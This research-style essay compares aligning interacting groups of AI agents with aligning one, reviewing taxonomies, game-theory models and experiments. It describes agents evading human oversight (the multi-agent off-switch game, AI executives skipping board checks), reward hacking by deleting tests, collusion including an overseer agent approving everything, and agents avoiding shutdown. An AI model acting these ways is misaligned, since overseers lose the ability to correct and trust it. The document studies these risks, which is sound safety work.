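# Aligning several interacting AI agents compared with aligning one: the evidence, and how neglected the research is

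## From one agent to several: what changes

An AI agent is a program that acts over many steps towards a goal someone gave it. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent reads a request, makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser or code editor, checks the results and revises the plan, without needing approval for each step. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal.

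Single-agent alignment means making one agent act as its principal intends. Multi-agent alignment means making several interacting agents jointly produce a result that the people concerned intend or accept. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, concluded from experiments on teams of agents that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a group can lack it even when every member has it. If so, a developer cannot rely on aligning agents one at a time and then deploying them together.

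### Aligning one agent

Training shapes an agent's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A coding agent's observations are the instructions, files and error messages it has received so far, and its action is the next command or message. The policy usually assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed. It is encoded in billions of numbers that training adjusts, not written by a programmer.

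To align a policy, a developer first has to decide what it should aim at. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) returns to the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. These can easily differ. For example, an agent told to make all the tests pass can follow the instruction but not the intention behind it by deleting the tests.

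The next step is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on such comparisons, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback. Each method relies on a stand-in for what the principal wants, so a model can score well on the stand-in without doing what the principal wants. The best-known result is reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task without doing the task as intended.

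Last, the developer tests the model, nearly always without other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers evaluate trained behaviours, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests, with one agent and one user. Companies report such tests in documents called system cards. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) found only two exceptions to single-agent testing in these cards: some basic tests of group capabilities in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents.

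### Adding a second agent

When two agents share an environment, the result of each agent's policy also depends on the other's policy. For example, whether driving on the left is safe depends on which side other drivers use, so testing it on an empty road cannot show whether it is safe in a given country.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on this. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a convention, which they describe as Indian, of pulling over to the left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. With it, they failed in 31 of 40. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers gave the two copies opposite rules, and it doesn't show how often such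 clashes would happen on real roads. It does show that two models can each do what they were trained to do and still block an ambulance between them.

Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Testing therefore has to cover groups as well as individual agents. Ten different agents need ten tests if each works alone, but they form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible trios. A group's behaviour may also change as its members adapt to each other.

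How far a properly aligned agent would foresee these problems and act to avoid them depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use a thin sense, in which an aligned agent acts on the values and preferences of its own principal. They note that some writers prefer a thick sense, in which what the system does must also be good. Under the thick sense, an agent that serves its owner by harming everybody else was never aligned, so some of the multi-agent problem disappears by definition. Other failures remain, such as the stuck ambulance, where both drivers meant well. Developers currently train and test for alignment in the thin sense.

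Conversely, a bad collective result does not prove that any agent in the group was misaligned. Großmann warns that an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, so anyone testing for misalignment has to specify the intended target beforehand.

### One operator or many

Some groups of agents belong to a single operator. A software company may put a manager agent in charge of eight coding agents on its private codebase, the kind of team Srinivasan and colleagues studied. The company can inspect, monitor, reprogram or stop any member. Its main worry is whether the agents work well together.

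Other groups form when agents run by different operators interact. For example, a shop's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's ordering agent, each serving a different principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes federated governance from open environments. Under federated governance, the organisations agree on common rules and infrastructure, much as air traffic controllers in two countries do to handle the same flight. In open environments, such as the public web, there is no central authority, and an agent may know little about the agents it deals with. These categories differ in who can intervene when something goes wrong, and intervention gets harder the further the arrangement is from a single operator.

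The open and federated cases will probably matter more over time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and raises the possibility that interactions among agents will outnumber those that involve people.

With several principals, two different things can go wrong. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which models the arrangement formally as a game, calls them problems of control and problems of cooperation. If a travel agent program books the wrong flight for its owner, that is a failure of control. It is a failure of cooperation if two such programs, each obeying its owner, bid against each other for the last seat on a flight and lose both owners money, when either owner would happily have taken a later one. The paper splits each problem into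 alignment (whether the parties have similar preferences) and capability (how good they are at satisfying them), so agents may fail to cooperate through incompetence as well as through opposed aims.

Dafoe and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), draw a similar distinction between "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination. Alignment is vertical because the human has priority over the machine, while horizontal coordination involves several principals whose preferences all count. In their view, research on vertical problems gives relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which are central to horizontal problems.

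### Counting humans and AI systems

Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), proposed a simple scheme that counts the parties, humans first:

- Single/single: one human delegates to one AI system, as when a person asks an assistant to draft a letter.
- Single/multi: one human delegates to several systems, as the software company does with its nine agents.
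- Multi/single: several humans delegate to one system, as tenants might with a program that sets the heating for their building.
- Multi/multi: several humans delegate to several systems, as the shop and its supplier do.

A "single human" can be an institution if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one party. They acknowledge that it is an open question when an institution meets that condition. In a later overview of AI research areas, Critch added the categories zero/single and zero/multi for research that involves no humans, such as training several programs to play against one another.

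The scheme came with a forecast, the "multiplicity thesis", that single/single delegation would turn into multi/multi delegation soon after it began to work. If researchers work out how one person can safely delegate to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use the system. The number of systems will also grow, because the creators will have reason to sell copies and rival groups will have reason to build their own.

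Critch and Krueger present both sides of whether anyone needs to prepare for that in advance. An optimist can cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that people sometimes coordinate in time without special technical help. It came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted too fast for their owners to keep up. Critch and Krueger decline to predict who is right and recommend preparing anyway. Critch went further, arguing that alignment research concentrates on single/single cases and that progress there is inadequate for preventing catastrophe. He thinks alignment researchers who treat the single case as a first step resemble the earlier AI researchers who built capabilities and left safety for later.

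The thesis has held up in one respect. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources observes that an organisation with one agent faces little barrier to having many. But counting the parties doesn't show how far their goals agree. Two strangers' self-driving cars are a multi/multi case, as are the shop and the supplier, but the car owners both want above all to avoid a crash, while the shop and the supplier disagree about the price.

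### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but still fail to act together well. Having the same goal means wanting the same outcome, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win are rivals, so they don't meet this condition.

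Conflict occurs when agents whose goals partly agree and partly clash end up with one outcome even though another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. War, lawsuits and overfishing all count. In a deliberately trivial example from the report, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This works well for the user, but it stops working once everybody has such an assistant.

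Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually at the expense of someone outside the group. From 2017, petrol stations in Germany widely adopted algorithms that adjust prices to market conditions. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. Margins are indirect evidence, and they cannot show that any company intended the result. No company needed to intend it, because a profit-seeking program may learn that matching a rival's high price earns more than undercutting it.

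More capable agents may make some of these failures rarer and others worse. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals oppose the result people want and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

The report then names seven risk factors, conditions that can produce any of the failures:

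- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something relevant that another does not, like the seller of a used car.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices can favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other can enter feedback loops, as the trading algorithms did in 2010.
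- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on joint gains, while the power to make them also makes threats believable.
- Emergent agency: a group can have goals or abilities that none of its members has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no termite could.
- Multi-agent security: groups open up new kinds of attack, for instance splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces for different agents.

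These factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. The evidence for the factors is also uneven. As of February 2025, the researchers knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, and they called their own discussion of it speculative.

### The three subareas

Research on these problems falls into three subareas. The first, coordination, covers agents that share a goal and must act together. The second, mixed incentives, covers agents whose goals partly agree and partly conflict. The third, emergent collective behaviour, covers patterns in a group that testing each member alone would not reveal.

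| Subarea | Agents' goals | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The same | Miscoordination | Two cars pull over to opposite sides |
| Mixed incentives | Partly agree, partly clash | Conflict and most collusion | Assistants reserve every table; pricing algorithms keep petrol dear |
| Emergent collective behaviour | Any | Can lead to all three | Trading algorithms amplify a market crash |

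The fit is imperfect. Emergent collective behaviour has no failure mode of its own and draws mainly on three of the risk factors: network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency. Collusion does not strictly require mixed incentives. For example, an AI system that checks another's work might come to share its goal and approve everything, which would defeat the many safety schemes that rely on one system overseeing another.

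Real cases can also combine these problems. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company delivering medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, so they need to coordinate routes and airspace. But the charity wants to distribute aid by need, each government favours its own citizens and the company wants to limit its costs. A remedy for either the coordination problem or the conflict over priorities may make the other worse. Anderson describes the same difficulty in training generally, where developers want agents that cooperate readily without colluding and resist exploitation without starting needless conflicts.

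Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare and aligning even one agent was still an unsolved problem. This is a claim about neglectedness, or how few resources a problem gets, which is used to estimate how much an extra researcher or grant would achieve. To choose between problems, funders and researchers try to measure neglectedness using funding, paper counts or personal ratings, such as the neglect scores Critch gave to ten research areas.

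## What theory says about groups of aligned agents

### From an optimum to an equilibrium

Game theory gives an exact way to state what changes when a second agent arrives. Theorists usually model a single agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S is the set of states the environment can be in. For a cleaning robot, a state records where the robot is and which rooms are dirty.
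- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

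J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

E is the average over chance, and the small numbers count time steps. The single-agent problem is to find the policy with the highest J(π). At least one such policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Alignment can fail because R does not capture what the principal wants, or because training produces a policy that does well on R in training and badly elsewhere.

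A Markov game extends this to n agents. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ, policy πᵢ and reward Rᵢ. The probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each agent's reward, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), depend on the current state and every agent's action. Agent i's value, Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), therefore depends on every agent's policy.

As a result, the best policy for agent i is usually defined only relative to the other agents' policies. If those policies are fixed, agent i can treat the other agents as part of the environment and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. But if the other agents are also learning, agent i's environment changes whenever their policies do.

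Theorists therefore replace the optimum with an equilibrium, a set of policies π* from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ

Here π₋ᵢ* means the equilibrium policies of everyone except agent i. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. A game can also have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one the agents reach. The two games below each show one of these problems and are simple enough to work by hand. Both last a single step, so the states and the discount factor drop out.

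### A game in which faithful agents fail their principals

Suppose two fishing companies share a bay, and each has an agent that decides how much to catch. Each agent can restrain its catch or overfish. The table gives the profit of company 1, then company 2, in millions:

| | Agent 2 restrains | Agent 2 overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

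This is the prisoner's dilemma. If agent 2 limits its catch, agent 1 earns its company 5 by overfishing and 3 by limiting its own catch. If agent 2 overfishes, agent 1 earns 1 by overfishing and 0 by limiting its catch. Agent 1 earns more by overfishing in both cases, and the same is true for agent 2. So both overfish, and each company gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both agents had limited their catch.

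Neither agent misread its instructions or pursued a goal of its own. Making agent 1 more faithful to its company would not change the outcome. If agent 1 held back on principle, its company would lose its last million, the rival would get 5 million, and the company's owners could fairly complain that their agent was not serving them.

Changing the game does help. A fine of more than 2 million for overfishing makes restraint the better choice whatever the other agent does. An enforceable contract also works, and repetition can work if the agents meet every season and value the future enough. If each agent restrains until the other overfishes and then overfishes forever, restraint is worth 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good when γ is ½ or more. However, permanent overfishing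 is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition doesn't guarantee restraint.

### A game with two good conventions

In the second game, the agents have exactly the same goal. Two firms make delivery robots that meet in narrow corridors. If both robots keep left or both keep right, they pass each other and each firm earns 10. If they choose differently, they block each other and each firm earns 0.

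Both conventions are equally good equilibria. Suppose each firm trains its robots only with copies of themselves, and training is equally likely to settle on left or right. Each firm's robots then score a perfect 10 in that firm's own tests. When the two firms' robots meet, there is a 50% chance that their conventions match, so the expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With ten equally good conventions instead of two, the expected score would be 1.

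This problem is much easier to fix than the one in the fishing game. One message or one published rule is enough, because neither robot has any reason to lie about which side it will take. In the fishing game, an agent does have a reason to lie, because it earns 5 if it promises restraint and breaks the promise.

### The off-switch game

Both games are about the agents' rewards, but a principal may care even more about whether a person can stop the agents when they are about to do something harmful. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let its principal correct it or switch it off. Agents are not automatically corrigible, because an agent that is switched off cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.

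*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It wants what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

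Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

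The result depends on how good the human's judgement is. In the same example, if the human makes the right call with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 4, which beats acting only if p is above 0.6. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

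Even with a single agent, corrigibility depends on other assumptions as well. The robot is willing to wait partly because the game is played only once and the human loses nothing by giving feedback, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes how small changes to either condition can remove that willingness. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. They found that an AI assisting a perfectly rational human would then sometimes avoid shutdown.

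### Two agents and one overseer

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that corrigibility in single agents often doesn't carry over to groups.

Agrawal and colleagues began with one agent and a fallible human. The human allows an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is close to 0 the human is nearly always right, and when β is very large the human chooses almost at random. The agent's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They proved that the agent waits for the human's decision if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). Outside that range it is confident enough to act, or to switch itself off, without asking. If σ and β are both 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

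The paper then adds a second agent, with one human overseeing both. Each agent can act, wait or switch off, and the two choose simultaneously without communicating. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, so the agents' goals do not conflict, but their beliefs about that payoff may differ. An agent counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. The group counts as corrigible if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and if, at every equilibrium, each agent estimates that waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. The paper considers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise.

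Their main example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so the firm earns 0.4 times what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 0.6 times what campaign 2 would earn alone. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign (μ = 0.48) and pessimistic about the other (μ = −0.48), with σ and β equal to 1. The table shows the firm's expected profit as agent 1 estimates it, then as agent 2 does:

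| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), and if agent 1 scraps, agent 2 also prefers to wait. Both are therefore individually corrigible. But if agent 2 waits or launches, agent 1 prefers to launch, and if agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. Each agent estimates that this is worse than if both had waited, just as both fishing companies would have been better off holding back.

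Waiting carries a risk that it did not have with one agent. The manager sometimes makes mistakes and could run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. An agent can prevent this by launching first.

Under the paper's general rule, when the other agent acts, an agent should consider only its marginal contribution, which is the difference its own action makes to the joint result. It waits if this contribution passes the single-agent test. For agent 1, the contribution is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Its mean is 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384, and its variance is 0.4² × (1 + 1) = 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.32/2 = 0.16. Sharing a budget has reduced the variance much more than the mean, which is now well above the limit, so agent 1 launches.

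The example uses 0.48, which is close to the single-agent limit of 0.5, but the same rule gives this result over a wider range of values. If each agent rates its own campaign at m and the other at −m, both launching is an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3, while each agent alone would wait at any m up to 0.5. For smaller values in that range, both waiting can also be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other.

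An earlier version of the paper has a second example, in which two countries' cyber-defence agents detect a threat to undersea cables. Agrawal and colleagues offer it as an illustration, separate from their formal framework. Each country gets 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. An agent does better by acting only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that the other will act. Under the definition of a corrigible group, the group fails if both acting is an equilibrium, even if the agents would usually both wait.

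The model leaves out much of what real agents do. It has a single human in charge, and Agrawal and colleagues expect several principals to make matters harder. Communication, or letting one agent move first, could help the agents settle on waiting, but it could also let them mislead each other. The agents' beliefs are also fixed. In the advertising example, each agent knows that the other expects its campaign to fail but doesn't revise its forecast, though a sensible forecaster probably would. Given these simplifications, the theorem shows that testing agents one at a time cannot certify a group as corrigible, but it doesn't estimate how often real groups would fail.

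In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) reached a more encouraging result for some special cases, including a game between an attacker and a defender and a game in which two agents share the same beliefs. They could make the agents corrigible by choosing what the agents believe about the game and about the human's rationality.

### When good properties carry over to the group

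The simplest condition is that the agents don't affect each other. If each agent's reward and next state depend only on its own actions, a Markov game splits into n separate problems, one for each agent, and solving all of them solves the game.

A weaker condition is enough for corrigibility. Agrawal and colleagues proved that agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together when the value of their combined actions is the sum of what each action is worth alone. Two campaigns with separate budgets and customers would qualify. When agent 1 compares acting, waiting and switching off, agent 2's contribution is the same in all three cases and cancels out, so agent 1 faces the same choice it would face alone. The argument works for any number of agents and any beliefs.

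The paper calls this condition "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the guarantee. Suppose the joint result is the sum of the two agents' effects plus a bonus of 0.15. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when alone, but when the other agent acts, its mean contribution rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it acts too. An agent with μ = 0.1 would still wait. Once effects stop adding up exactly, the guarantee no longer covers every corrigible agent, but agents well inside the limit can tolerate some interaction. A designer could therefore aim for roughly additive effects, which the paper suggests as one design approach, and a safety margin.

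An overseer who never errs also solves the problem in this model, because waiting then only gives the overseer more options, and the overseer always picks the best. Agrawal and colleagues show this for agents that know all the values. It also holds for uncertain agents, because the comparison holds for every possible pair of values. The failure in the advertising example therefore comes from interaction combined with a fallible manager, and reducing the manager's errors is one way to fix it.

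In the corridor game, agents with a shared goal can coordinate with either a common convention or a reliable way to communicate. Agents with partly opposed goals need something that changes the payoffs, such as the fine or the contract in the fishing game.

Some properties, by their nature, hold for a group whenever they hold for every agent in it. If no agent ever deletes a file, the group never deletes a file. A limit on a total doesn't carry over this way, since every boat can stay within its own quota while the fleet empties the bay. Even when a property does carry over in principle, it can be harder to guarantee as numbers grow. Critch calculates that to be even 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each, which few tests of a single agent could establish.

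### Is aligning each agent enough?

The fishing game shows that agents can serve their principals faithfully and still produce a result that all the principals regret. It leaves open whether such results could be catastrophic, and whether researchers need to work on them before they know how to align a single agent.

Critch considers single/single alignment inadequate for existential safety, which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction. He expects successful alignment to fill society with fast, capable systems, each serving somebody, until people can no longer follow what is happening or hold anyone accountable for it. According to the *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, solving single/single problems might even make things worse by speeding up the deployment of powerful systems into a multi/multi world that nobody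 has prepared for.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, disagreed with Critch in an online discussion. He accepts that many important problems would remain after people can align AI, but he thinks aligned AI would give people default ways to approach them. Firms and governments could use it to represent their shareholders and citizens, and to negotiate and draft agreements. In his view, improving institutions is among the most important things anyone can do, but most of that work doesn't look like computer science. He asked Critch which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce.

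Critch answered with a story about automated companies. Each has an AI chief executive that regularly checks with the board that it is still doing what the board wants. The checks are slow, and companies that skip them grow faster, so each board tells its AI to skip them while wishing the other boards wouldn't. Over time the companies trade mainly with one another and serve human needs less and less, until they use up resources that people need to live. Critch sees this as a failure to bargain, because the boards needed an agreement to slow down and didn't get one. He mentions that antitrust law can forbid competitors from making such deals.

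Christiano replied that these AI systems are plainly misaligned. He argued that an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. To him, a system that keeps its board content from day to day while moving steadily further from what the board wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. In Critch's account, alignment is a matter of degree, and each board knowingly gave up a little of it for speed.

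This disagreement is only partly about the meaning of a word. Skipping the checks is a collective action problem, like overfishing, and an honest adviser does not change the payoffs. If the AI warns its board but the board still fears being outcompeted, it may go ahead anyway. The warning helps only if the boards can act on it together, or if someone with power over them can.

Another participant in the discussion argued that a handful of governments have enough economic and military power to force AI developers to slow down. The participant reasoned that these governments already regulate companies for much lesser reasons than human extinction and have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. Aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger, and there are few enough leaders to strike a deal. On this view, aligning individual systems removes most of the risk. Critch was less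 confident. His personal estimate was a 10% or greater chance this century that two or more cultures gradually give up control over their AI until humanity dies out, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

Another reply was that military leaders might delegate to AI systems that sincerely try to help but bargain badly and commit their countries to automatic retaliation. A war could then start too fast for people to stop it, even if everyone involved meant well. The defender of individual alignment doubted that leaders would delegate so much to such incompetent systems, since a capable adviser should be able to forecast the danger. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this part of the dispute is about the agents' capability, not their alignment.

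### Training, learning and levels of organisation

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, broke the wider case into parts in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what a human mind can. The claims are:

1. Training agents together is one of the likeliest ways to produce AGI.
2. It is also one of the most dangerous.
3. Standard safety techniques won't work for it.
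4. It makes important new safety techniques possible.
5. The first AGIs will enter a world that already has many AIs nearly as good.
6. People will deploy AGIs as groups.
7. Poor coordination among deployed AGIs is a major source of existential risk.
8. Conflict among them could cause suffering on a large scale.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. The case for the second is that competition with other people may have given humans their talent for deception and appetite for power, and competition between agents in training could give AI the same traits. The case for the sixth is economic. Once a developer has trained an AGI, copying it is a cheap way to get more work done, and the copies will do better if they share what they learn.

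The seventh is Critch's claim. Ngo was unconvinced, because he thought nobody had yet given a compelling explanation of why interactions between many aligned AIs would be catastrophic. Critch's example was the 2010 flash crash. A commenter thought near misses between nuclear powers were a better example, because AI systems acting for rival states would face the same pressures with more destructive technology. The nuclear example is stronger in one respect, since the harm would be hard to undo, whereas markets can recover from a crash. But it also counts against Critch's claim, because those states have so far avoided nuclear war each time.

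Another commenter objected that claims five to eight are reasons for people working on AI governance to think about many systems, which they have always done, but not reasons to change technical alignment research. Ngo replied that the number of systems can change what a technical researcher has to check. Someone might be confident that one AI system is not working against them without being confident about a thousand copies working together. An AI that behaves well in almost every situation might also still behave badly under threat, and people who make threats deliberately choose extreme situations.

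The arguments so far mostly assume that an agent stays as aligned as it was at release. Akbir Khan questions that assumption in *Why multi-agent safety is important*. He compares a new AI system to a child who shares all of its parents' views on the first day of school, and whose values are harder to keep steady in a class of thirty than if the child were taught alone.

Khan argues that other agents make two familiar problems harder and create two new ones. Robustness, or behaving well in unfamiliar situations, is harder because developers cannot simulate every agent that theirs will meet, especially agents smarter than any in training. Interpretability, or working out why a model does what it does, is harder because agents may develop ways of communicating that people cannot read. The first new problem is that agents whose goals partly clash can fall into mutual hostility that is hard to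 escape. The second is that agents learn from each other. A nearly aligned agent might see a rival produce more energy by damaging the environment, mistake it for a well-behaved expert and copy it. The rival may then copy the changed agent, and both drift away from alignment. This can happen without further training, because what a language model reads can be enough to change its behaviour.

Khan's case depends on a forecast that many competing systems of similar ability will improve over months or years while learning from the real world. Khan also assumes that the daily checks on each agent miss small changes. If developers caught and corrected those changes, single-agent methods would cover much of the problem.

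Großmann (November 2026) draws the broadest conclusion. If a developer relies on a model's alignment to justify releasing it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate test, the model's own alignment did not guarantee that the group would be aligned. The same problem arises when the group interacts with companies, courts and governments, so people have to establish alignment again at each level.

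He also describes harms in which no AI system does anything forbidden. A small group of hackers might abandon an attack because the target runs on software they don't know. An AI could make the attack feasible by explaining the software, interpreting logs and adapting code, each of which is a reasonable request. AI could also make official complaints and applications so easy to write that the offices receiving them can't cope. Christiano's kind of reply could apply to the first case, because a better-aligned system might recognise what the hackers were doing. The second case is harder to answer that way, since every applicant may have a legitimate reason to apply.

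Großmann cites experiments in which groups of agents behaved worse than their members did alone, but concedes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments are good evidence that today's safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, but they cannot refute Christiano's claim, which is about agents that are actually aligned.

### The premises that decide the dispute

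Whether aligning each agent is enough depends on what an aligned agent must be able to do. If it only has to carry out its principal's wishes, the fishing game proves that alignment isn't enough. If it must also foresee a disastrous race, warn its principal and negotiate a way out, many of the stories above count as failures of alignment or skill. The second definition makes it more plausible that aligning each agent is enough, but it also makes alignment much harder to achieve. A developer who has met only the first standard can't rely on arguments that assume the second.

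Even the most capable negotiators need agreements that the parties will keep. In the fishing game, two such agents still overfish if they have no contract, face no fine and won't deal with each other again. Christiano's position is strongest where courts or governments can enforce a deal, or where a few powerful parties can watch each other. It is weaker if thousands of actors can each do serious damage, or if cheating is hard to detect.

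Some participants in the discussion with Critch suggested that aligned AI could itself work out how to make AI systems cooperate, so human researchers have little need to start now. This remaining premise holds if AI that can solve the problem arrives before AI that causes it, and if competitors wait for the solution. Critch expects the pressure to deploy to come before the solution does.

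## Experiments on coordination between agents that share a goal

In the corridor game, two robots with the same goal needed only one message to avoid blocking each other. Real tasks are harder because agents also have to work out what the others need to know, and when. Researchers usually measure how well agents built on language models do this by giving the same task to a group and to a single agent. If the single agent succeeds and the group fails, the agents can do the work but are failing to coordinate.

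That trouble may come from a lack of skill, such as not noticing that a colleague needs a certain fact, or from a failure of alignment, such as knowingly reporting work that the agent hasn't done. The two need different remedies, and some of the results below distinguish between them more clearly than others.

Anthropic's August 2026 study covers several kinds of shared task. Its researchers tested six Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5), though not every model in every experiment. Each group usually consisted of copies of one model. In the two largest shared-goal experiments, each agent had its own virtual machine, which works like a separate computer, and could post on a forum that the whole group read. Other parts of the study covered agents that make identical choices and agents with conflicting interests.

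### Searching for bugs

In the first experiment, 45 agents received the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers ran agents that worked alone, each assigned to a different section of the code.

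With Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model processes. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, roughly three times the independent agents' 3.2.

Much of the difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents were confined to the core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside them. Without those, the group found about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, which is only about one and a half times the independent agents' rate. That figure is rough because the group's 27 million tokens include any it spent searching outside the core directories. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable within the core code.

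The group and the independent agents found largely different vulnerabilities. Only 12 appeared in both sets, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. A company that wants to find as many as possible therefore has reason to use both methods.

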